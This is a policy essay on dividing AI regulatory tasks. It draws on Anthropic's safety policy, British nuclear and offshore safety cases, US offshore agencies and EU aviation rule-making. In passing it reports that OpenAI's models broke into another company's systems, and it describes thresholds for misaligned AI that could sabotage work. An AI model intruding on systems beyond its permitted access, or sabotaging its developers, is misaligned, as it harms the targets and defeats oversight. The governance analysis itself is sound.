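# Who should write binding AI rules and who should review developers' safety frameworks

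## The tasks to be divided, and what a developer's safety framework is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of them publish a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests its models for, which findings count as a warning, and what the company does in response. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union back to these documents.

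Each developer writes its own safety framework, so somebody else may need to judge whether it is good enough, and that person needs a rule to judge it by. The question of who should judge and who should write the rule became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Some developers now want outside judgement themselves. Anthropic argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws which only make developers publish their safety practices are no longer enough. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for mandatory testing by government agencies, by private organisations that they license, or by both, which leaves open how the work should be divided.

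### Four tasks and a ladder of rules

Regulating a dangerous technology requires four separate tasks. The first is to decide what risk is acceptable, meaning how much danger society will bear in return for the benefits. Experts can estimate the chance that a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but their expertise can't settle whether a chance of one in a million a year is tolerable. The second task is to write binding rules that turn this decision into duties a company can follow and a court can apply. The third is to review each developer's safety framework against those rules. The fourth is to enforce the rules by investigating companies, fining them or ordering them to stop.

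The work can go to government, meaning ministers or department heads who answer to a legislature or an elected head of government. It can also go to a regulator, which has legal powers over firms and makes individual decisions with some independence from ministers. Private assessors can do some of it too.

Binding rules come in several legal forms, and the form usually determines who controls the content.

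| Instrument | Who usually controls it | Legal force | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Binding | A new vote |
| Delegated rules | A minister, commission or agency, using a power in a statute | Binding | A new rule, often after public consultation and sometimes subject to a legislative veto |
| Code of practice | A regulator or a drafting group, often with approval from government | Usually not binding; shows one accepted way to meet a duty | Redrafting and fresh approval |
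| Guidance | The regulator | Not binding; explains how the regulator reads the law | A decision by the regulator |

For example, a statute could require developers to keep the risk of mass-casualty attacks acceptably low. Delegated rules under it could require a test for biological-weapons capability before every release. A code of practice could describe a kind of expert testing that satisfies the requirement, while letting developers show compliance in other ways. Guidance could then explain whether "release" includes letting the company's own staff use the model. An official can correct the guidance in weeks, whereas the statute may go unchanged for a decade. But the people who control the lower levels are further removed from voters, and a definition of "release" can contain a great deal of policy that is easy to miss.

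A safety framework is a company policy, so it is not on this ladder. It has legal force only where a statute or rule gives it some, for instance by requiring the developer to have a framework, publish it, follow it, or satisfy a reviewer with it.

### What a framework contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, is a useful example of a safety framework because it is long and explicit. It covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

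The policy centres on a table of capability thresholds, each describing what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of these weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, once people rely on such systems enough for sabotage to be plausible.

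The remaining threshold, for automated research, illustrates how hard these lines are to draw. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend points to still faster progress. Doubling the rate is harder than it sounds, because it means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and doubling the rate would require a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

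Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed set of tests. It sets out that argument in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the evidence on what its models can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

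Anthropic's safeguards for the lower weapons threshold are fairly concrete: classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, staged attacks on its own defences, rewards for outsiders who find holes, and measures against theft of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For the higher thresholds, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model. That would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, develop better attacks on its own safeguards, check its models'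 behaviour systematically and publish reports, but it does not guarantee the result.

In-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether training or deployment goes ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to guard its public mission, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve a report in advance only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rival models create much of the danger anyway.

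Under this policy, Anthropic does all four tasks itself: it weighs risk against benefit, writes the thresholds, judges its own case and investigates its own breaches. But the company writes in the same document that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

### How a developer rewrites its framework

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

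The most important rewrite was version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. Anthropic's previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. The new version moved the demanding standard into its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research.

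The promises that remain are conditional and are listed in an appendix on competitors. In the July text, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and its own protections fall short of theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

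Anthropic gave up an obligation to stop work on a dangerous model, but it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April on its page of policy updates. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore went a little too far in reporting that the company would not stop if a rival had already released a comparable model.

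Commenting on the rewrite, GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not honour in practice, though the net effect depends on how Anthropic acts and how other developers respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, and both imply, for the design of regulation, that other people should not rely heavily on a commitment a developer can withdraw, even for good reasons.

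A developer with discretion can also become more cautious. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model in research on later models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company used the extra weeks to move technical staff onto safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its model weights. These measures put Anthropic at a real disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, but the company adopted them voluntarily and could drop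 them.

### Compliance audit and adequacy review

Two kinds of outside check on a framework are easy to confuse. A compliance audit determines whether the developer follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether following it would keep risk acceptable.

Suppose a developer promises to test for biological-weapons capability once a year, to treat any score below 95% as safe, and to hold a meeting about anything higher. It runs the test, records 94% and releases the model. A compliance auditor would find that the developer kept its promises, but an adequacy reviewer would ask why the threshold is 95%, what happens to models released between annual tests, and what the meeting is supposed to achieve.

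Anthropic provides a milder example. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work. A compliance auditor would have faulted the three-day delay under the old policy but passed a round finished nearly three months later under the new one. Someone reviewing the policy's adequacy would have to judge whether six months is short enough, given how fast models improve. Anthropic also disclosed in the review that some tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. This lapse seems more serious because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is, although Anthropic judged the added risk to be low.

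Under version 3.4, Anthropic commissions a third-party compliance review about once a year that focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It has a separate process for outside experts to examine the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which comes closer to an adequacy review. These experts may publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. Anthropic has to commission this expert review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a model that the company itself has concluded is past the automated-research threshold and omits important information from its public version.

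Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much depends on that conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of Anthropic's August report along with other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the determination on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A document on its newest model, dated the day before, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though it noted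 that the assessment was uncertain. These statements are compatible, but if experts with deep access can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor trigger for a legal duty unless the law also names who decides.

A compliance auditor can therefore work from the developer's text alone, but an adequacy reviewer needs the rule-writer to provide a standard from outside that text. If no authorised body has set a level of acceptable risk, the reviewer will end up choosing one.

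### Five tests

The same five questions apply to every way of dividing the tasks, in older industries as well as in AI.

- **Can a developer know its duties in advance?** "Make a strong argument for safety" leaves room for new methods, but Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A developer needs to know whose idea counts before it spends months training a model.
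- **Can the rules change at the pace of the technology?** Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the idea has been hard to pin down. A minister who had copied the February wording into delegated rules would have needed two amendments in five months to keep up.
- **Is someone answerable for the level of risk?** At present two company officers decide whether the benefits of a model justify its dangers to everybody else. Moving that decision to a regulator or a licensed assessor brings in an outsider, but the public can remove neither of them at an election.
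- **Does the reviewer have the skill and the access?** METR could test Anthropic's reasoning because it saw unpublished data, and it saw them on terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information from the published review. Expertise is scarce as well: Anthropic describes its external reviews as an experiment, for which no well-established organisations or procedures exist.
- **Can two bodies make conflicting demands?** One authority might order a developer to publish its test results so that outsiders can check them, while another orders it to withhold the same results because they would help an attacker. Dividing the tasks makes such a clash possible, unless the law states which order prevails.

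## Nuclear and offshore safety in Britain: ministers make regulations, the regulator judges the safety case

Since 1974 Britain has divided responsibility for safety in dangerous industries between ministers and arm's-length regulators. Ministers make the regulations, and a regulator decides whether each operator has shown that its nuclear site or oil platform is safe. Some British proposals for frontier AI follow the same pattern. The existing division is not strict, because the regulator also drafts most of the regulations, writes some binding rules itself and has for decades chosen the level of risk that counts as acceptable.

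### From general duty to licence condition

The main duty in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is very general. Employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament left the details to regulations made by the Secretary of State, meaning whichever cabinet minister is responsible for the subject. Normally, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, consults other departments and organisations, drafts a proposal and submits it to the minister. The minister can enact the proposal as it stands or modify it, and can also make regulations without a proposal from HSE. The minister must consult HSE before modifying a proposal or making regulations without one, but doesn't have to follow its advice. HSE can't make regulations itself. Parliament can annul the regulations a minister makes.

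HSE also approves codes of practice, but needs the minister's consent to do so. Departing from a code is not itself an offence. But if HSE prosecutes an employer for breaching the underlying duty, the court will treat the departure as proof of the breach unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way.

A parallel set of powers covers nuclear sites. The government set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as an agency of HSE in April 2011, as the UK government's *Energy Act* policy brief records, and Parliament later made it a separate statutory body. Section 74 of the *Energy Act 2013* allows the Secretary of State to make "nuclear regulations" for safety, security, transport and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts civil material to weapons). These regulations can create offences, give ONR new functions and modify parts of the older Nuclear Installations Act 1965.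 The minister must consult ONR first, except when adopting ONR's own proposal unchanged. Ministers have more control over security, where ONR needs their consent before it issues guidance that touches on government policy. The UK government's *ONR Report to Parliament* lists this consent power among those the Energy Secretary used in 2015–16.

ONR's own power to write rules comes from the 1965 Act. Only a corporate body with a licence from ONR may use a site for a nuclear plant, as ONR's *Energy Act 2013* page explains. ONR attaches conditions to the licence, and breaking one is an offence. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, counts 36 standard conditions. Many of them require the operator to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for some activity, such as producing safety cases, modifying the plant or preparing for emergencies.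 ONR wrote the conditions, decides what "adequate" means and takes action against operators that fall short.

Wording this general rarely needs amending when the technology changes, which would be an advantage in AI. But an operator can't learn its duties from the text. It has to look up what "adequate" means in ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and the technical guides beneath them. ONR wrote these to help its inspectors reach consistent judgements, but Fingleton found that designers commonly treat them as a list of requirements. Much of what governs a nuclear operator in practice is therefore guidance, the lowest level in the hierarchy of rules.

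### A safety case from submission to decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular plant is safe enough for a particular use. The operator writes one before each main stage of a plant's life, from construction to decommissioning, and updates it whenever the plant changes significantly. ONR's inspectors test the case against the assessment principles and question its weak points. The operator then revises it, and ONR decides whether to permit the next step. The operator remains responsible for safety even after ONR has given permission. Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose.

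Hitachi-GE, a Japanese-American venture, put its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor through an early version of this process called a Generic Design Assessment. This voluntary review lets a company test a design before anyone commits to a site. The Energy Secretary must approve a company's request for an assessment, but the regulators make the technical judgement. ONR examines safety, and the environmental regulators examine discharges and waste.

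Hitachi-GE's design placed the spent fuel pool on the reactor's operating deck, as boiling water reactors normally do, and the company argued from international experience that this kept the risk low enough. Some ONR inspectors disagreed. Sizewell B, Britain's newest working reactor, has a 30-centimetre limit on lifts, and they treated that limit as established good practice even though the two designs differ fundamentally. The alternatives discussed included a second lifting system, a major redesign of the building, and ramps, one of which needed a 230-metre structure and, in effect, a new layout for the whole site. Some of these options would have increased the risk, according to Fingleton. ONR eventually accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

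During the same assessment, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency air filters to the exhausts of two areas of the plant. Fingleton says the filters cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for members of the public, that is 0.0001 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year. A single transatlantic flight exposes a passenger to about 0.08 millisieverts, 800 times as much.

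ONR confirmed in December 2017 that the design was acceptable for use in Britain, but to build it an operator would still have needed a site licence, environmental permits, planning consent from a minister and a government ruling that the benefits justified the exposure to radiation. Hitachi suspended its project in Wales in 2019 after failing to agree financing terms, and nobody has built the reactor in Britain.

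No regulation settled the dispute over lifting. The company and the inspectors disagreed about whether one plant's practice should bind a very different plant, and they had no agreed way to decide. Fingleton's account calls for some caution because he does not publish the evidence behind his case studies or give the inspectors' reasons. But even if the inspectors' position was reasonable, the company could not have known in advance that a height limit at Sizewell B would matter to its own design.

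### What "reasonably practicable" requires

A safety case must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator compares the benefit of each possible safety measure with its cost in money, time and trouble. It may refuse a measure only if the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, and the required disproportion grows with the risk. Fingleton reports that in practice, to justify refusal, the cost must be ten times the benefit if the plant's risk is at the upper limit of what ONR will normally tolerate, but only equal to the benefit if the plant already meets ONR's modern benchmark.

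Suppose a new valve costs £1 million and would prevent an accident with a 1 in 100 chance of happening during the plant's life. The accident would do £20 million of harm, including a monetary value for any deaths, so the valve's expected benefit is £20 million ÷ 100 = £200,000. An operator at the upper limit must spend up to ten times that amount, £2 million, so it has to fit the valve. An operator at the benchmark has to spend only up to £200,000, so it can leave the valve out. This difference is sensible as long as everyone knows where the two levels lie.

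Parliament put no such factor in the 1974 Act. The idea that the cost must be in "gross disproportion" to the benefit comes from judges, who have not been consistent about it. Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether his comment binds other courts. Operators still can't be sure how much the law requires them to spend on safety.

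### The regulator's one in a million

HSE, rather than ministers, also set the figures for tolerable risk. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into building Sizewell B, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the risks that nuclear power stations may impose on workers and the public. HSE did so in 1988, issued a fuller version in 1992 and extended the approach to all industries in 2001. It suggested that a worker should normally face no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the job each year, and a member of the public no more than 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as "broadly acceptable" and does not normally press for further reductions. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

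ONR converted the lowest figure, one in a million a year, into a radiation dose. Under the standard model of radiation harm, risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, and each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds a 5% chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year. This became ONR's "Basic Safety Objective" for people outside a nuclear site.

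| Yearly dose to a member of the public | Added risk of fatal cancer | What the figure represents | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 millisieverts | 1 in 1,000,000 | Level at which inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements | ONR, from HSE's risk figure |
| 0.3 millisieverts | About 1 in 67,000 | Recommended planning ceiling for a single source | International and British radiation-protection bodies |
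| 1 millisievert | 1 in 20,000 | Legal limit | Ministers, in regulations |
| 2.7 millisieverts | About 1 in 7,400 | Average British exposure, mostly natural and medical | Nobody |

The regulator's objective is 50 times stricter than the limit in the ministers' regulations. Its defenders reply that it binds nobody and only tells inspectors when to stop seeking lower doses. But ONR also says its objectives reflect modern standards and expectations, and Fingleton found that both operators and inspectors treat them as targets. ONR's predecessor lowered several of the objectives in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, not because scientists had changed their estimates of the harm. An operator that does better than the objective can therefore end up with a stricter one.

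Fingleton thinks it excessive to set a target at less than a hundredth of the radiation people receive anyway. But nobody can switch off natural radiation, whereas an operator chooses to run a reactor, so society may reasonably hold the operator to a stricter standard. How strict the standard should be is a value judgement, and Fingleton's more important complaint is about who made it. He thinks government should decide how society weighs the benefits and risks of nuclear power, and regulators should apply that decision. Ministers failed to decide, so the regulators made the judgement themselves. HSE had noticed the problem itself, writing in 2001 that it would be "quite proper for Government (as opposed to HSE)" to consider the wider benefits of a hazardous activity.

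### Piper Alpha and the Department of Energy

Offshore oil came under this system later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, workers there removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas condensate escaped and exploded, and the fire burst the large gas pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to other platforms.

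At the time of the Piper Alpha disaster, the Department of Energy both promoted oil production and inspected platforms for safety. Its inspectors had visited the platform only weeks earlier and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, considered their inspections superficial. He also criticised the detailed regulations they enforced, because a company could comply with each one without examining how the whole platform might fail. The government accepted all 106 recommendations in his November 1990 report.

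The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991, so that officials who wanted more oil no longer supervised the inspectors. In 1992, ministers made regulations that required every operator to submit a safety case covering the major hazards on its platform, how it managed them, and how people would find shelter and escape. An existing platform could not continue operating after November 1995 unless HSE had accepted its case. Most safety frameworks for AI lack this requirement that an outsider with legal powers accept the company's own argument before the company may proceed.

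### The evidence on results

No installation in British waters has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety-case regulations took full effect. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the regulations work, because such disasters were already rare. If the old system had produced one every 20 years on average, a 30-year run without one would still have had about a 22% chance of occurring. Companies also improved their equipment over the same period, and no comparable group of British platforms stayed under the old rules. Cullen's reforms changed both the regulator and the method of regulation, so it is impossible to tell from the accident record which change mattered more.

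The nuclear record has the same weakness, because a good record doesn't show how much of the caution behind it was necessary. Fingleton calls the record excellent, and most of the organisations he consulted stressed how much people at home and abroad trust the regulators. But one nuclear weapons site, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing successfully for less onerous earthquake protection on a new facility. ONR's counterparts abroad also accept higher routine radiation doses as planning levels, and Fingleton's report contains no evidence that their public comes to more harm.

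Cost is just as hard to attribute. Fingleton says Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He considers regulation central to the decline, but he also blames slow departments and an industry with so little competition that it gains little from cutting costs. In response to his review, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) adds that 22 years passed between Sizewell B's first chain reaction and the start of work at Hinkley Point C, during which most of the skilled workforce retired or left. A country that builds reactors so rarely would probably overspend however it divided regulatory tasks.

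### The American agency that combined everything

The United States provides a contrast with the British reform. In 1982 the Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's income from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The department began to break up the agency the next month. By the end of 2011 one office collected the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

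Only half of that separation remains. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April 2026 that it would recombine leasing and safety, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, puts both functions in one new bureau under one director. Revenue collection is still separate, and the safety regulations adopted after 2010 stay in force.

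Interior gives practical reasons for the merger. The two bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and the department expects a single body to move experts more easily between nearly 2,000 leases and some 12,000 inspections a year. Its *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* page adds that the merger should make decisions more consistent. Interior also argues that reviews of the disaster found its root causes in the companies' operations and not in the agency's structure. This argument is weaker, because a conflict of interest can stop inspectors from catching a company's mistakes even if it doesn't cause them. The Sabin Center's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026) attributes the agency's break-up partly to its conflicting missions and partly to poor oversight. The July order presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's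 "energy dominance" priorities, so the bureau that inspects rigs now has an explicit interest in more drilling.

*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmental groups object that the merger reverses a central reform. In a letter covered in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, Democrats described the separation as a "firewall" between resource development and safety oversight, and questioned why the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the separation to the independent commission that investigated the accident, although Interior had ordered the first break-up in May 2010, before the commission reported.

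There is no evidence yet on how the merger affects safety, since the new director has nine months to settle the bureau's structure and a year to report on its inspection programme. But the merger shows that the separation was fragile, because one Interior Secretary's order created it and another order removed it, without a vote in Congress. Parliament established ONR by statute, so a British minister who wanted to merge it into the energy department would have to persuade Parliament first.

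### The 2025 taskforce: separate bodies, unclear rules

The British arrangement avoids the conflict of interest that worried Cullen, but Fingleton's review is strong evidence that it doesn't guarantee clear rules. The Prime Minister announced the taskforce in February 2025, and it reported that November with 47 recommendations. Its task was to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. It took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so it was more likely to notice too much caution than too little. Even so, much of what it describes concerns the difficulty of finding out what the regulators want more than how strict they are.

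Fingleton found that a regulator will often tell an operator that its proposal is "not good enough" without saying what would be. ONR does this on principle, because if it designed the solution, it would take on responsibility that is supposed to be the operator's. But operators respond by guessing. One told the taskforce that it had rejected modular construction, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked. Operators also seldom contest a decision, because they fear delay or damage to their reputation and expect adding a safety measure to be less trouble than arguing. Safety cases have grown so long and technical that the people who run the plants struggle to use them, and operators and some regulators pay consultants to write and assess them.

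Regulators also overlap. A single defence project can face as many as six, with none in charge of the others. Their demands are sometimes incompatible, which is the danger that the last of the five tests describes. At Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, a specialist contractor had been removing asbestos under an approved plan for four years when a change of regulators led to its withdrawal. The site's operator had to get a second asbestos licence, although the contractor already held one and the work did not change. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million, and postponing the next phase cost another £4.5 million.

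At Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, senior people from six organisations, including the energy department, ONR and the Environment Agency, have met every quarter since 2014 to remove obstacles to cleaning up the site's most hazardous waste. Fingleton credits the group with real progress, but notes that the approach has worked less well at sites without such an urgent shared priority.

His main structural proposal is a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members and the chief nuclear inspector as chair, to make the final decision on major or disputed questions. He also wants ministers to define tolerable risk and direct ONR to treat any risk below the broadly acceptable level as low enough, unless there are compelling reasons not to. These proposals overlap, because the commission's decisions would include "defining acceptable levels of risk", the task he tells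 ministers to take back from the regulators. If ministers and the commission disagreed about the acceptable level, an operator would be no better off than it is now.

The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days. *Unlocking the future*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, records that the Prime Minister issued a "strategic steer" to the industry and that the government published nine principles for applying ALARP and its environmental equivalent. The government's full response, published in March 2026, calls its own regulatory framework "unclear, duplicative" and promises to merge the defence nuclear regulator into ONR by the end of 2028. The government made ONR the single point of contact on projects with several regulators from 31 March 2026, and expects the new commission to be fully working by summer 2028. The UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators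 and industry* (2026), published the same day as the response, sets an earlier deadline of December 2027 for the whole programme. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that operators' senior executives have committed to simpler safety case documents, with new methods in full use by mid-2027.

The government's response is less decisive on acceptable risk, a question that Fingleton says only government can answer. The government says it will take responsibility for defining what is tolerable, but it gave the work to an independent panel of experts, with a deadline of June 2026. It asked the panel to interpret a number that a regulator chose in the 1980s, barred it from changing HSE's framework or indicative figures, and excluded the legal dose limits and the standard model of radiation harm from the review. ONR is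 to "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's advice in guidance due in December 2026. Ministers also plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would at least give operators an authoritative text.

It is also unclear which minister should answer for the result. ONR reports to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no policy on nuclear power, because ONR grew out of HSE. Several people told the taskforce that this weakens accountability. The energy department has the expertise, but it also promotes nuclear power, so placing ONR there would recreate the conflict that Cullen removed from offshore oil. Fingleton found no clear solution and made no recommendation.

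The government has since moved some way towards that conflict. It intends to give ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals for economic growth, climate and national security, so that the regulator can consider the benefits of nuclear power. This would let ONR avoid requiring safety spending that does more harm than good by delaying clean electricity. It would also make the inspectors who judge a reactor's safety case partly responsible for getting it built.

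## Aviation: an expert agency drafts, a political body adopts, and review is partly delegated

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts technical rules for aviation, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts them. The Commission may not change their content without first coordinating with EASA. This protects the expert drafter better than the British system, in which a minister can rewrite a regulation drafted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) after consulting it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and certifies aircraft, but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees.

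### From an opinion to a certificate

The EU's civil aviation statute, Regulation 2018/1139, sets broad requirements. For example, a company that designs aircraft must have a management system that controls safety risks. To fill in the details, EASA publishes a draft, takes comments and sends the Commission a final version called an opinion. The Commission discusses it with experts from the member states and adopts a binding regulation. EASA calls these regulations "hard law" and issues the "soft law" beneath them itself, by a decision of its executive director.

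An acceptable means of compliance is a kind of soft law that describes one way to satisfy a binding rule. An aircraft manufacturer may use a different method, but it must first explain the method to the authority and get approval. Under HSE's codes of practice, by contrast, an employer may not learn that its alternative was inadequate until HSE prosecutes.

Another kind is the certification specification, a technical standard for an aircraft, engine or part. These specifications are not binding on their own. But when a company applies for a type certificate (the approval of a new design), EASA tells it which requirements the design must meet, and these then bind the applicant. If the design has a novel feature that the specifications don't cover, EASA can write special conditions for it. This lets the agency respond to a new technology one product at a time, without waiting for the Commission.

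EASA reviews the companies that design aircraft. National authorities review most factories, and EASA inspects the national authorities. *SECTION I* (EASA, 2018), the statute's chapter on these tasks, reserves some decisions for the Commission. EASA can't fine a company, but it can ask the Commission to impose a fine of up to 4% of the company's annual turnover. If EASA exempts a company from a rule for more than eight months, the Commission checks whether the exemption was justified.

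### One rule from 2017 to 2025

The closest thing in aviation to an AI developer's safety framework is a safety management system, a company's own system for finding hazards, judging the risks and checking that its precautions work. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, published a standard that would require aircraft designers and manufacturers to have one. European law already required parts of such a system, but adding the rest took years.

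| Date | Step | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2017 | Terms of reference for the new rule | EASA |
| 17 April 2019 | Public consultation opens | EASA |
| 21 December 2020 | Opinion sent to the Commission | EASA |
| 10 December 2021 | Adoption of the binding rule | Commission |
| 16 December 2022 | First acceptable means of compliance | EASA |
| 7 March 2023 | Rule begins to apply | EASA and national authorities |
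| 7 March 2025 | Deadline for approved design companies to correct shortcomings | EASA |

The whole process took seven years and eight months, excluding some early work. EASA's *Embodiment of Safety Management System (SMS) requirements into Commission Regulation* (2016) dates the start of a wider safety management project to July 2011. EASA took longer to draft this opinion than Anthropic took to rewrite its safety policy eight times.

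Most of the delay came before the political step. EASA took 41 months to produce its opinion, and the Commission then took just under 12 to adopt the rule. EASA spent much of its time on consultation. It surveyed 293 organisations and 11 authorities before drafting, and then received 2,651 comments on the draft, according to its *Opinion No 04/2020* (2020). The European Parliament could have blocked the Commission's rule but did not object, as Parltrack's *Management systems and occurence-reporting systems to be established by design and production* records.

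The American experience also suggests that having one body draft and adopt rules would save little time. In December 2020, Congress ordered the FAA to write an equivalent rule. The FAA published it 40 months later, in April 2024, and gave manufacturers until May 2027 to comply. Two examples can't establish a general pattern, but in both, most of the delay came from technical work, consultation and the time companies needed to adapt.

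Dividing the work caused a timing problem in Europe. EASA waits for the Commission to adopt a rule before it issues the means of compliance. EASA's *ED Decision 2022/021/R* (2022), which explained how companies could satisfy the new rule, came only 81 days before the rule applied. It was also incomplete, because with the date approaching EASA released the parts that companies most needed and left the rest for later. Companies knew their legal duty for a year before EASA officially explained how to meet it, although the two-year correction period reduced the effect on design companies.

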